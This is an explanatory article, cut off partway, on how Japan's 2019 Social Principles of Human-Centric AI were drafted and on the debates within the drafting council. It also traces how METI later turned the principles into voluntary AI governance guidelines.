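# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) and METI's work to put them into practice

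## Society 5.0 and the drafting of the principles, 2016 to March 2019

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are a Japanese government policy statement on how society should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a committee of cabinet ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, adopted them on 29 March 2019. The statement contains three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, sustainability) and seven principles, and it has no legal force. Much of its later importance comes from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which presented its own reports and guidelines on AI governance as putting the principles into practice. How accurate that description is depends partly on how the principles were drafted. The drafters expected others to write the detailed guidance, and METI officials were present during the drafting.

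### Society 5.0

In 2016 the government's Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, a five-year programme for research and innovation, introduced "Society 5.0", so named because it would follow hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, quotes the plan's description of a "super smart society" that joins digital and physical systems so closely that people get the goods and services they need, when they need them, whatever their age, gender, region or language. The planners expected this society to achieve economic growth and solve social problems at the same time.

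A 2017 Cabinet Office film shows what Society 5.0 might mean for one person. It follows a high-school girl in the countryside, where buses run without drivers and robots till the fields. Osamu Sudoh, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the drafting of the Social Principles, brought up the film at the fifth drafting meeting in September 2018, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第５回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). He and his colleagues had watched it and asked what stood in the way. No such buses existed yet, and somebody would have to work out what laws, inventions and schooling such a place would need.

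Sudoh called this preparatory work "AI-Ready". The document came to centre on the AI-Ready Society, one that has changed its people, institutions, industries and governance so that it can use AI well. Business helped shape the phrase. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, used it at the first meeting in May 2018 when presenting the work of a task force at Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society at the University of Tokyo, objected in September that the phrase did not say what a society should be ready to use AI for, which could include misuse or military use.

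Wright sees technological determinism in all this, with society adapting to AI instead of the reverse, and finds it similar to what Japanese planners had promised about the information society since the late 1960s. The adopted text, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, gives the criticism some support, since a footnote describes the AI-Ready Society as "a society adapted to the use of AI". But the text also includes Ema's question, requiring people to settle "What are we using AI for?", which leaves the choice of purpose with them.

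### The ministries and their earlier texts

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the ministries, ran the drafting. METI, which oversees industry, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, had a particular stake in it. All three bodies already had their own work on AI, none of it binding. MIC described its approach as soft law, meaning rules and guidance that aim to shape conduct without legal penalties.

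The Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on AI and Human Society met six times between May 2016 and January 2017. Its 2017 report grouped the issues under ethical, legal, economic, educational, social and research headings, and included a warning about systems that manipulate or rank people without their knowledge. The report set out questions for ministries and for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies that was then preparing its own AI recommendation.

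In July 2017 MIC's expert conference, which Sudoh also chaired, published draft guidelines for AI research and development, with nine principles for developers that included transparency, controllability and accountability. MIC offered the guidelines to other countries as a basis for discussion. In 2018 the same conference produced draft utilisation principles, which covered those who use AI or supply data for it.

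At the first meeting, Yohei Matsuda, head of METI's information economy division, described guidelines on contracts for data and AI. He reported that when a large company with data wanted to work with an AI start-up, internal clearance between the business, research, legal and patent departments could take about a year. To address this, METI offered a range of model arrangements, which its panel tested on eleven real cases, six about data and five about AI, that companies had supplied under confidentiality agreements. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines. METI was therefore already writing detailed, voluntary guidance for business before the Social Principles existed, so the principles cannot be the origin of that practice in its later guidelines.

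In September 2018 the Cabinet Office secretariat suggested a principle under which the parties would divide intellectual property in trained models along the lines of METI's contract guidelines. Ema doubted that such detail belonged in the principles. The October outline kept only a general aim of finding intellectual property arrangements suited to the age of AI, and the adopted text does not address the subject.

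Relations between the ministries may have been strained. One of the three committee members whom Wright interviewed in 2021 described a "political struggle between three ministries" over who should "own" AI. According to this member, MIC coined the term "AI network society" because networks fall within its remit, whereas AI as an industry would go to METI and AI as a technology to the education and science ministry. This is one person's recollection, and another interviewee attributed the term to a Japanese view of humans and machines as interdependent. The minutes of the October meeting, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第６回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), offer at most indirect support. In them, an official acknowledged criticism that the government's existing AI plan merely stapled the ministries' projects together, which suggests that the ministries were working separately but not necessarily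 that they were in conflict.

Wright also describes the Social Principles as essentially a consolidation of MIC's two texts. This seems right for privacy, security, fairness, transparency and accountability, but less so for other parts of the document. Neither of MIC's lists has a principle on education, fair competition or innovation, and the AI-Ready vision had come through Keidanren.

### Who sat on the drafting council

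The Review Council, as the body that wrote the principles was then called, met eight times between 8 May and 13 December 2018. The Cabinet Office convened it jointly with five ministries, including METI and MIC, to produce a text that Japan could take to the G7 and the OECD. At the first meeting, Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the prime minister, said that Japanese society was slow and could not make decisions, and asked for a quick result that the government could revise later.

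The appendix to the adopted text names 25 people. Eleven held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and the AI developer Preferred Networks. Kitano ran Sony's computer science laboratories. The others were mostly university professors and heads of public research institutes, along with a practising lawyer, an executive of the Japan Medical Association and the secretary of a volunteer group on technology for older people. No trade union was represented, although the members repeatedly discussed jobs that AI would eliminate.

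Wright cites Ema's figure that women made up only 13.8 percent of the drafters. Judging by given names, the appendix lists four women among 25 members, or 16 percent. Ema may have counted a larger membership than the final list, since four out of 29 would give 13.8 percent. The difference hardly affects the criticism, which Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and one of the men on the council, had already made. He told the October meeting that the council's membership was too male, after attending a UNESCO round table where half the speakers and about half the audience were women.

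### What the members disputed

An early disagreement was about whom the document was for. Yutaka Matsuo, chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association, said in May that ethics work was pointless unless Japan won in industry, and that it might already have lost. Kitano compared the situation to being five goals down away from home. Hori thought Japan's wins and losses had little place in a text for the whole world. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, objected to the competitive view on practical grounds. He argued that other governments would not listen to principles that Japan openly justified by the advantage to its own firms, so Japan needed fine words that also served its interests.

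Something close to Ohya's position prevailed. In September the secretariat explained that a draft principle on the free flow of data was written with the giant platforms in mind. The adopted principle on fair competition refers to dominant countries and companies in general, without naming any.

The title also drew objections. Hori worried that the Japanese phrase for "AI society" sounded like a society made up of AIs. Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer of Yahoo Japan, wanted to delete "human-centric", arguing that anything artificial is by definition made by humans. Sudoh kept the term because Western governments and researchers already used it.

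#### Ideals or rules

Ohya also made the best case for some legislation, arguing in May that being too wary of it carries its own risk, because a public that meets an unexpected danger in an unregulated field may demand severe rules. Ohya's example was drones, which went unregulated for a time and then came under strict rules that took great effort to loosen. Light legislation in advance could protect developers from that. Takashi Egawa of NEC, standing in for a colleague in September, drew the opposite lesson from the internet. Nobody in the 1990s had foreseen what it would become, Egawa argued, so it was wiser to begin with guidelines and technical standards, which are easier to change. Sudoh replied that this was exactly the council's position.

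On 27 November 2018 the business daily Nikkei led its front page with a report that described corporate accountability as the main pillar of the principles and mentioned legislation. Worried enquiries followed, and Sudoh opened the eighth meeting on 13 December with a correction, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). He said that neither the government nor the chair and vice-chair had any such plan and that, like the OECD, they wanted to build up best practice on a non-binding basis.

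Later in the meeting, Yutaka Hattori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether the text was a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether anyone could punish a breach. Sudoh answered that it was a statement of ideals without binding force, and that the hope was that others would write guidelines reflecting it. The secretariat agreed. This exchange is the clearest justification in the drafting record for METI's later work, although Sudoh did not name METI or anyone else to write the guidelines.

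The structure of the document left room for such guidelines. In September, Kitano had observed that most published AI principles were for developers, and suggested writing one set for society and another for development. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks asked whether this had not been a council on social principles all along. The December draft had both sets, with about six examples of development principles. The adopted text omits the examples. It states that developers and businesses "should establish and comply with" their own principles, in line with the social ones, but does not specify what those should contain, so it gave companies little practical guidance.

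Wright sees the lack of enforcement and concrete detail as a sign of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to put off regulation. The council was at least open about the choice, but Ohya's drone argument remained unanswered, and the case for waiting depended on the belief that someone would introduce firmer rules if voluntary ones failed.

#### What counts as AI

At the first meeting, Yusuke Doi of Preferred Networks, standing in for Maruyama, raised the problem of defining AI. The term could mean a general intelligence like the robots in Japanese comics, automation and linked information systems, or statistical machine learning, and an argument about one of these might make no sense for another. Matsuo added that a vague definition would let companies evade any principle, and asked whether Google was an AI.

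Maruyama's solution was to define AI broadly, as advanced information systems in general. Kitano argued in December that because AI usually works as one component of a larger system, a narrow definition would invite endless disputes over whether a given product counted, and any developer who won such a dispute could ignore the principles. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN was less sure and wondered whether the definition should mention autonomy or intelligence, as the engineering association IEEE did. Sudoh reported that the OECD's experts had failed to agree on a definition either.

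The adopted text therefore covers "highly complex information systems in general", and the drafters explained there that a stricter definition did not seem appropriate yet. This wording closes Matsuo's loophole. It is so broad that it would be hard to use in a statute, but that mattered little because the document carries no penalties.

#### The military clause

At the first meeting, Ataka proposed that the principles forbid, as a rule, the use of AI in weapons on land, at sea, in the air or in cyberspace. One of Wright's interviewees recalled a debate about a "uniquely Japanese" principle of this kind, in the spirit of Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. Most other members hesitated to put something so political into an official document, and the council dropped the idea so that other countries, especially the United States and China, could accept the text.

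The minutes confirm that a member made the proposal. They also show that the October outline included a broader clause against developing AI technology that harms people. The clause is missing from the secretariat's summary of the December draft, and the adopted text has no equivalent. The interviewee is the only source for why it was left out.

### METI's requests in December

Matsuda spoke twice at the eighth meeting, after wondering aloud whether an official should. Matsuda first asked for the passage on governance to include "architecture", a term then used in the government's AI strategy talks for the overall design of a system, including its rules. Within this architecture, legislation would cover some matters and the private sector's own voluntary codes would cover others. Sudoh called the point important and promised to look for a place to add the term.

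In the adopted text, "architecture" appears only in the passage on social systems, which calls for flexible designs that allow systems to expand and connect. The Cabinet Office's minutes show that this wording was in the draft before Matsuda spoke. The idea of voluntary codes had more success. The final governance passage mentions codes of conduct and calls for action through law and also through industries "taking the initiative" with suitable technical means. The secretariat's summary of the December draft has nothing like this, so METI may well have prompted it. But earlier in the same meeting, Sudoh had said that the text needed more on governance and more encouragement for industry, because the OECD was writing about both.

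Matsuda's second request was to add "trust", on the grounds that companies should explain their systems in order to earn public trust in new technology. Kitano agreed at once, having chaired a working group on the theme at the Partnership on AI, an international body that large technology companies had founded. The word appears in the sixth principle, on fairness, accountability and transparency, where Nakagawa had suggested putting it. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, had supported adding safety and trust in September, before METI asked.

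The word that would later matter most to METI was "agile". In December, Maruyama complained that the governance passage no longer mentioned agility. Hori had avoided the English loanword and written that government should act nimbly and across ministries. Hori explained that Ema, editing for the general reader, had replaced this with a phrase about always addressing the latest issues. Sudoh wanted the idea restored, and remarked that the Japanese government used the word "agile" without giving it any substance.

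The adopted English text of the Social Principles refers to "flexible and effective measures" and to the need to keep updating goals as society and technology change. It does not use the word "agile". METI could therefore find the substance of its later agile governance model in the Social Principles, but it had to supply the name and the method itself.

### Consultation and adoption

After the eighth meeting, Sudoh, Kitano and the secretariat took charge of the last revisions. The government then put the draft out for public consultation, and the secretariat planned to hold the council's next meeting after collecting the comments.

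Meanwhile, in December, the council's members agreed to move it from a council on AI technology strategy to the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, where ministers were preparing a national AI strategy that would include the principles. Sudoh said the move would make the drafters' authority and responsibility clear. The document re-establishing the body, with its name shortened to the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, is dated 15 February 2019. Six weeks later the ministers adopted the principles, in time for the G20 meetings Japan was to host that year.

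## What the adopted text says: three values, seven principles

The document the ministers adopted is eleven pages long in English, excluding its appendix. It sets out three values, then describes a society that could live by them, then gives seven principles for that society. Two paragraphs cover developers and businesses. The English text is a translation and differs in a few places from the Japanese original, the Council for Integrated Innovation Strategy's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019).

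### The three values

In the document, dignity means that people use AI as a tool to extend their own abilities. They should not depend on it too much, and nobody should use it to control people's behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability covers new businesses, narrower social disparities and action on environmental problems such as climate change.

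An earlier outline listed five elements under the heading "happiness". When the secretariat cut them to three in November 2018, an official explained that dignity concerns the individual, diversity and inclusion concerns individuals living together, and sustainability adds the dimension of time, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The adopted text does not rank the values, so it offers little guidance when they conflict, such as when a system that saves energy also makes its users more dependent.

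### The AI-Ready Society

The next layer describes what would have to change in five areas:

- **People** should understand AI's strengths and weaknesses, including bias in data, which may be statistical, social or the work of malicious users.
- **Social systems** such as health care, finance, transport and energy should be able to change as AI develops, and should share an infrastructure for using data.
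- **Industry** should compete fairly, offer flexible work and invest in start-ups.
- **Innovation systems** should let universities, companies and the public take part in developing and evaluating AI, with data in a form that AI can analyse.
- **Governance** should bring government, business, researchers and the public together to identify problems, assess effects and decide on rules, standards and codes of conduct.

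The adopted text calls the five areas equally important, wording the secretariat added at the suggestion of the chip maker Intel. Most of the section describes a desired end state, and it gives no ministry a task or deadline.

One sentence differs between the Japanese and English versions. According to the Japanese text, people need to consider what the five areas should look like, keeping in mind how they interact with technical progress. The English version has "we are advancing technological developments" in those areas. Anyone who relies on the English version will find the document more driven by technology than the original.

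In the December draft, the passage on people promised that AI would free them from simple and heavy labour. Kitano objected that some people live by such work and are good at it. Ohya suggested adding "unwanted" to the description, but Kitano pointed out that simple jobs may disappear whether or not the workers want to keep them, and that society would have to help these people find something else. Nakagawa proposed cutting the phrase. The adopted passage mentions only creative and productive work for many people. Elsewhere the document provides for retraining adults, but it leaves out Kitano's point and never treats job loss as a problem in its own right.

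### The seven principles

The seven principles are meant for society as a whole and "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". The text uses "must" often for a document without legal force.

#### Human-centric

The use of AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights guaranteed by "the Constitution and international standards". People must decide for themselves how to use AI, while developers, providers and users share responsibility for the consequences according to the nature of the problem. They should also make systems easy to use, so that people with little technical knowledge can benefit.

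The rights clause is among the firmest in the document, and it took several attempts to write. The secretariat first listed ideals such as freedom and equality. Hori replaced the list with a reference to the constitution, fearing that a list would seem to permit the violation of anything it omitted. Sudoh then added "Japanese" to specify which constitution. At the December meeting, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan, Kitano objected that Japan's constitution is practically impossible to amend, so the principle could not adapt if the idea of human rights widened.

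Ohya saw two options. The text could refer to "the constitution and international norms". Readers in each country would then think of their own constitution, and international agreements would supply a common standard. Those agreements also cover privacy, which the Japanese constitution does not list. Or the text could refer only to fundamental human rights. This would cause fewer disputes, but a government might claim that preserving national unity was a human right. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, the practising lawyer on the council, preferred the second wording because a totalitarian constitution might leave out freedom of religion.

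The adopted text uses the combined wording, which was already in the consultation draft, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*. This partly addresses Fukuoka's worry, since international standards still apply where a national constitution is inadequate.

The council later rejected a more practical safeguard. In the public consultation, which drew 115 comments, the electronics industry association JEITA proposed leaving room for a person to intervene where appropriate, given the maturity of the technology and its effect on society. The secretariat drafted a phrase to this effect, noting that the EU's draft guidelines contained a similar idea, such as a stop button. The members turned it down at their meeting on 28 February 2019, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Nakagawa thought that Europeans saw AI as a tool under complete human control, whereas the council had in mind systems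 that work alongside people. Hori mentioned research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI usually did better than humans. Kitano argued that where a system's quality was assured, inserting a human could lead to deaths.

Kitano's argument is sound for proven systems. But JEITA had asked for intervention to depend on how mature the technology was, and the council did not explain what should happen with unproven systems.

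#### Education and literacy

Under the adopted text, policy makers and managers must understand AI accurately and know how to use it ethically. Users should understand it in general terms, and developers should study business models, social science and ethics as well as the technology. Everyone, from early childhood to old age, should have the chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, whether they specialise in the arts or the sciences. Maruyama had asked in December for the higher standard for policy makers and the broader education for developers.

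This principle was the easiest to turn into a programme, because the government runs much of the education system. Less than three weeks after the adoption, the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019) set out an expert proposal for the national AI strategy. Under the proposal, half a million university and technical college students a year would learn the basics of AI, and 250,000 would learn to apply it in their own fields. The government had prepared the strategy alongside the principles, so these targets are not simply a result of this principle.

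#### Privacy

AI can infer a person's politics, finances and tastes from data about their behaviour. Everyone who handles personal data, including the government, must therefore avoid using it in ways that people did not want and that put them at a disadvantage. Systems that use such data should have ways to ensure that it is accurate and legitimate, and to give the people concerned a real say.

The December draft was stricter, requiring any AI system that used personal data to ensure the data's accuracy and let the person be substantially involved. Fukuoka thought this went further than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to object to certain automated decisions, and he worried about its effect on targeted advertising. Ohya, who had helped to write the passage, replied that it was far weaker than the GDPR because the draft required involvement,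 not control or consent. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan Nipponkoa said that his company already regarded customers as the owners of their data and planned to manage it at close to the GDPR's level. Although not all businesses wanted a looser rule, by the time of the consultation the council had changed "must" to "should" and limited the requirement to the parts of the data that bore on privacy.

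The consultation draft already said that protection should depend on how important and sensitive the data was. A company pointed out that a system recommending novels doesn't need to be as accurate as one estimating whether a borrower will default. In response, the secretariat extended the idea of sensitivity to the principle's opening paragraph. It also added that not all AI increases the risks of using personal data, and that there should be technical and other safeguards where AI threatens to harm individuals. This proportionate approach is sensible, but it left businesses to work out for themselves how sensitive their data was and what that required of them.

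#### Security

Under this principle, society should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, support research on assessing and reducing those risks, and avoid depending on one AI system or a small number of them. Apart from the warning about dependence, the principle is vague, and its duties fall on "society," which nobody can hold to account.

The council kept one warning that a commenter wanted to soften. The draft stated that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and the commenter advised against such an absolute statement. Tomoyuki Higuchi, director of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, replied that people who overlook AI's defects will use it for tasks beyond its ability.

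#### Fair competition

No country or company may use a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly. Countries also may not use such a position to infringe another country's sovereignty, and companies may not use it to compete unfairly. AI should not unduly concentrate wealth and social influence in a few hands. Fukuoka, who worked on this principle, said he had worded it carefully to avoid criticism.

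The consultation draft presented a concentration of AI resources as the cause of such abuses. The adopted text says "Even if resources related to AI are concentrated", there must be no abuse, which removes the suggestion that concentration itself is to blame. The principle is fairly clear about which outcomes it forbids, but it gives competition authorities no role in preventing them. The Cabinet Office's April 2019 summary kept the sentence on dominant countries and left out the one on dominant companies.

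#### Fairness, accountability and transparency

People must not suffer unjustified discrimination because of characteristics such as race, gender, age or religion. They should receive suitable explanations and have opportunities to discuss how AI is used, and some mechanism must ensure trust in AI, its data and its algorithms. Although the principle does not name the developers and operators of AI, they would have to do most of this, so the company representatives on the council examined its wording closely.

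The December draft required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa replied that hardly any ordinary company could then build an AI system. For example, if an employer gave every employee a health sensor, some would not wear it, and sensors often fail to record values. Yutaka Kidawara, who ran AI research at the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, asked whether fairness would oblige his institute to add every dialect to a speech recognition system if it added one. He suggested judging fairness in light of what a system was designed to do.

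The adopted text calls for fair treatment "under AI's design concept". Developers can meet this more easily than a demand for complete data, but outsiders would find it harder to check because the design concept is the developer's own. The principle's opening sentence still rules out undue discrimination against people who use AI, so good intentions would not fully excuse a discriminatory system.

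The duty to explain changed in a similar way. The draft called for an explanation of how the system operates. Ohya thought readers would take this to mean its internal workings, and Nakagawa doubted that anyone could explain those intelligibly. Kitano said that people use smartphones without such an explanation, and that 99 percent would not understand one. Under the adopted wording, people should be told that AI is in use, how its operators obtain and use the data, and what measures ensure that the results are appropriate. After the consultation, the secretariat kept the "must" in the Japanese sentence despite objections from the computer company Fujitsu and the software industry group BSA. However, the explanation could now vary with the use as well as the situation.

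The word "accountability" caused part of the trouble. The usual Japanese translation, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means a duty to explain. Ohya thought it a poor translation but too well established to drop. Sudoh traced the English word to accounting, saying that lords once kept books on their land and people, and that in a democracy those in power must open their books to the public. On this view, accountability means showing that one has used power properly, which a technical description of an algorithm may not do. Kitano feared that Japanese readers would see a duty to explain where foreign readers saw accountability, and wanted to use the English word, spelled in Japanese characters, with a definition. The adopted text prints both terms side by side without defining them.

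#### Innovation

The principle calls for universities, companies and governments to cooperate across borders, and for researchers to be able to move between institutions. It also calls for "AI engineering" (reliable methods for developing, testing and operating AI) and for the use of data across borders without monopolies. The government must reform regulations that stand in the way. This is the only sentence in the seven principles that assigns the government a task by name.

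After the consultation, the secretariat drafted a second task, to release government data in a form that AI could analyse. Kitano noticed that this would cover all government data, and the commitment does not appear in the adopted text. The secretariat had also written that data should circulate across borders. Nakagawa warned that Japanese law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, and the final version refers only to using data effectively across borders.

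### What the document left to developers and businesses

The last part of the fourth chapter leaves developers and businesses to write their own principles for the research, development and use of AI. It adds that countries should seek a consensus on such principles in a non-binding framework. A diagram at the front of the English text shows what was meant to supplement the Social Principles: "Individual Principles, Guidelines, Guidance, Rules, etc."

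The council deliberately left this part thin. In November, Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, pointed out that MIC's conference had already spent a year or two on the subject, and proposed that the council focus on the social principles, which were new. Kitano agreed that the discussion elsewhere had largely settled what developers should do. His task force at Keidanren was to write the principles for companies, and it published them in February 2019 with a five-level scale for judging how ready a firm was to use AI. The scale runs from companies that do not understand AI and leave their systems entirely to suppliers, to companies whose data flows in real time and whose staff all understand AI. It was meant to make managers more ambitious, and it gave engineers no method for testing a system for bias.

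Some companies wanted more guidance. IBM Japan wrote in the consultation that security measures could be costly and technically difficult, and suggested guidelines to show businesses what to aim for. The secretariat replied that government, companies and industry bodies should consider this in future. The softer wording of the principles had made such guidance more necessary, because they now called for explanations suited to the use and protection suited to the sensitivity of the data, but gave no method for deciding what was suitable. METI would have to address this in its later work.

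### Comparison with the EU draft

In December 2018, while Japan was finishing its draft, an expert group advising the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Japan's Cabinet Office compared the two texts for the February meeting and found them broadly the same. The Japanese text had more detail on education, while the EU text had more on building safeguards into a system's design and on remedies for harm, such as compensation and apology.

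According to the secretariat, only Japan's text had principles on fair competition and innovation, and an official suggested presenting these abroad as original contributions. The differences are real, but they partly reflect what each group set out to write. The Europeans were drafting ethics guidelines for AI systems, while the Japanese document was a plan for society, so competition and innovation were obvious topics to include.

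Only the EU text had a checklist for assessing whether a system met its requirements. The secretariat translated the checklist for the members and thought it could be useful for Japan's work. The adopted principles contain no such checklist, so Japanese companies had no comparable way to check their systems.

A footnote in the Japanese original lists concerns from the EU draft on which the European experts had failed to agree: identifying people without consent, hidden AI systems, scoring citizens without consent, lethal autonomous weapons, and possible longer-term dangers. The Council for Integrated Innovation Strategy adds that Japan too should consider these as needed. The footnote is the closest the adopted text comes to the military clause that the drafters had dropped. It appears in neither the consultation draft nor the English version.

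### Influence on the OECD principles

It is harder to establish whether Japan's text also shaped the AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019 and that the G20 drew on for its own in June. Japan had the opportunity to influence them, since Sudoh and Hirano both belonged to the OECD's expert group, which began work on its text in September 2018, and presented the Japanese principles there. Sudoh told the council in December that the OECD's secretariat thought highly of Japan's contribution, and that a member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called the council's work excellent. The OECD group was discussing human-centred values, well-being, fairness, transparency and accountability, which all appear in the Japanese document too.

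However, these reports come from the Japanese side, and none identifies a passage in the OECD text that came from Japan. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of Japanese influence, because the EU's experts and many companies were using it too. Some of Japan's influence may also have come through MIC's earlier guidelines. At a G7 meeting in Montreal, Hori found that Canadian and European participants had read MIC's reports closely.

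The evidence that the OECD influenced the Japanese draft is more direct. In November, Hinae Niori, who ran the company manma, pointed out that the OECD had made trust one of its two main themes and that the Japanese draft did not mention it. Sudoh agreed to add it, a month before METI made the same request. In December he called for more on governance and industry, also drawing on the OECD's drafting.

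## METI turns the principles into guidance, 2019 to 2022

In June 2019, less than three months after adopting the Social Principles, the government published its national AI Strategy 2019. The strategy incorporated the principles and made them part of a bargain with business. According to Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, the government would ensure "immediate removal of institutional and policy obstacles", and companies would comply with the principles. The government thought that competition between the United States and China had left Japan behind, and it wanted Japanese industry to lead in applying AI.

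Companies could hardly comply with principles that left the details to them. When the government revised the strategy, it therefore asked the relevant ministries to consider what regulation, standards, guidelines and audits would suit Japan, "for the purpose of operationalizing the AI Principles" (quoted in METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, 2021). This is the clearest mandate for METI's later guidance. The same sentence also called for an approach that would help Japanese industry compete and make the public more willing to accept AI. Ohya had advised the drafters not to use competitive advantage as a public justification, but it was now an official aim of the work.

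### Goals in place of detailed rules

In 2019 METI had already set up a study group on the broader question of governance in Society 5.0, led by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa. Matsuda, the official who had attended the drafting meetings, was in its secretariat. METI published the group's first report, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, on 13 July 2020 (METI, 2020). Wright dates the report to 2019, perhaps because METI had released an earlier text in December 2019. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *I&J and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry Organize Workshop* (2020) mentions that earlier text.

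The report opens by offering a framework for "the new governance model to realize Society5.0". Neither its prefaces nor the opening of its executive summary mentions the Social Principles. The group instead cited a June 2019 statement by G20 ministers on removing barriers to innovation. The report and the principles both derive from Society 5.0, but this is weak evidence that one led to the other.

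Yanagawa argued that the usual way of making law no longer worked. Separate laws regulate each industry, but digital businesses operate across industries and change faster than parliament can amend those laws. Companies also know far more than the government about what their systems do. And because software increasingly controls what companies do, someone has to translate laws from ordinary language into code, which only the companies can currently do.

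The group proposed that laws should set goals, such as safety or fairness, and let companies choose how to meet them. Companies would have to explain their choices, and users and communities would help judge the results. The group also used the word "architecture" to mean the design of digital and physical systems, which determines what people can see and do. Matsuda had wanted this word in the Social Principles. The idea came from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who lists architecture with law, markets and social norms as forces that regulate behaviour.

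George Shishido, the group's vice-chair, wrote that goal-based laws should secure human rights, fairness and safety, and that the aim was not merely to ease regulation. The group also wanted penalties large enough to make companies comply and proportionate to the risk and the effect on society. Under its proposal, when an autonomous system caused an accident, investigators would concentrate on finding the cause, and prosecutors could defer charges in return for information.

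### The case for voluntary guidance

METI then applied this model to AI through an expert group chaired by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. The group issued an interim report for public comment on 15 January 2021 and a revised one, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), on 9 July. METI broadened the group's membership after the comments, and only the revised report mentions representatives of consumer organisations. The members included Fukuoka, who had worked on the fair competition principle.

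The connection with the Social Principles is explicit in this document. The opening pages cite the revised strategy's request, and the group later describes the principles as "Goals shared by the government and companies". It places them, together with the OECD's principles, at the top of a four-layer structure. The second layer is general rules for AI, which may be guidelines, laws or technical standards. The third is rules for particular uses or industries, and the fourth is monitoring and enforcement.

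The experts started from the study group's view that detailed laws are too slow and can hold back innovation. Setting goals avoids this problem but doesn't show employees how to apply a principle in their daily work. An industry group had tried to turn AI principles into internal company rules and concluded that it needed something practical between the two. The experts therefore recommended an intermediate guideline. They wanted it to be voluntary because a binding one could harm innovation just as a detailed law could.

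The gap was real, and the drafting council had heard similar requests from business. The last step is less convincing, because the study group had objected to laws that prescribe methods but favoured laws that set goals. The AI experts kept the goal-based model but took their goals from a document without legal force. A company that ignored those goals faced no penalty unless it also broke an existing law, such as one on privacy or product safety.

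METI deemed general binding requirements for AI systems "unnecessary at the moment". The experts based this on industry opinion and on efforts to teach consumers about AI. For industry opinion, they relied heavily on comments that companies and trade associations had sent to the European Commission. Many of these favoured soft law, but many also accepted regulation of high-risk uses in theory, provided that the Commission defined the scope carefully. Consumer education is an even weaker reason, because the experts themselves observed that it only works if companies give consumers proper information.

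By July 2021 the experts could also compare the European Commission's proposed AI regulation. They found that some of its requirements, such as risk management and representative data, matched voluntary good practice that various countries and organisations had set out. They took this as a reason to watch for international harmonisation, though it could also have supported binding rules, since companies that followed such guidance would have had little to change.

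The experts did not rule out all regulation. They said that authorities in fields such as cars and health care should continue to make their own rules, and that any compulsory rule should depend on how people use a technology. For example, someone who unlocks a phone with face recognition has chosen to use it and can switch it off, unlike people in crowds that cameras follow through a city. Even for the cameras, the experts suggested only that operational guidelines might be necessary.

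They list issues that remain unresolved. Companies might have too little incentive to use a voluntary guideline, so the government could perhaps give extra points in procurement to those that respected the principles. It might also be better to monitor the guideline's use only "loosely", for instance through a survey.

### The Governance Guidelines

METI published the recommended guideline on the same day as the revised report. *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) opens with the Social Principles, lists all seven, and gives its aim as "supporting the implementation of the AI principles". *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), dated 28 January, keeps this introduction. A small change limits the definitions of developers, operators and data providers to those acting "as a business".

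The Governance Guidelines are for these three kinds of company and mainly concern machine learning. This scope is much narrower than the Social Principles' "highly complex information systems in general", though METI suggested consulting the guidelines for other opaque software that could replace human decisions.

The guidelines are built around 21 action targets, made up of 14 main targets and seven more detailed ones beneath them. Each is a general statement of what a company that develops or operates AI should do if its systems could harm society to some degree. METI added practical examples written as if companies were describing their own experience, but the examples are hypothetical and companies may ignore them.

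#### How the six steps work

A company begins by analysing **conditions and risks**. Its managers should find out what harm similar systems have caused, what the public will accept, and how experienced their own staff are. METI pointed to Keidanren's scale of AI readiness for assessing staff experience. A company might conclude at this stage that it should not build the system.

The next step is **goal setting**. The company considers whether to write its own AI policy based on the Social Principles. It may instead adopt the principles themselves as its goals, or set no goals if it judges the possible harm to be minor and can explain why.

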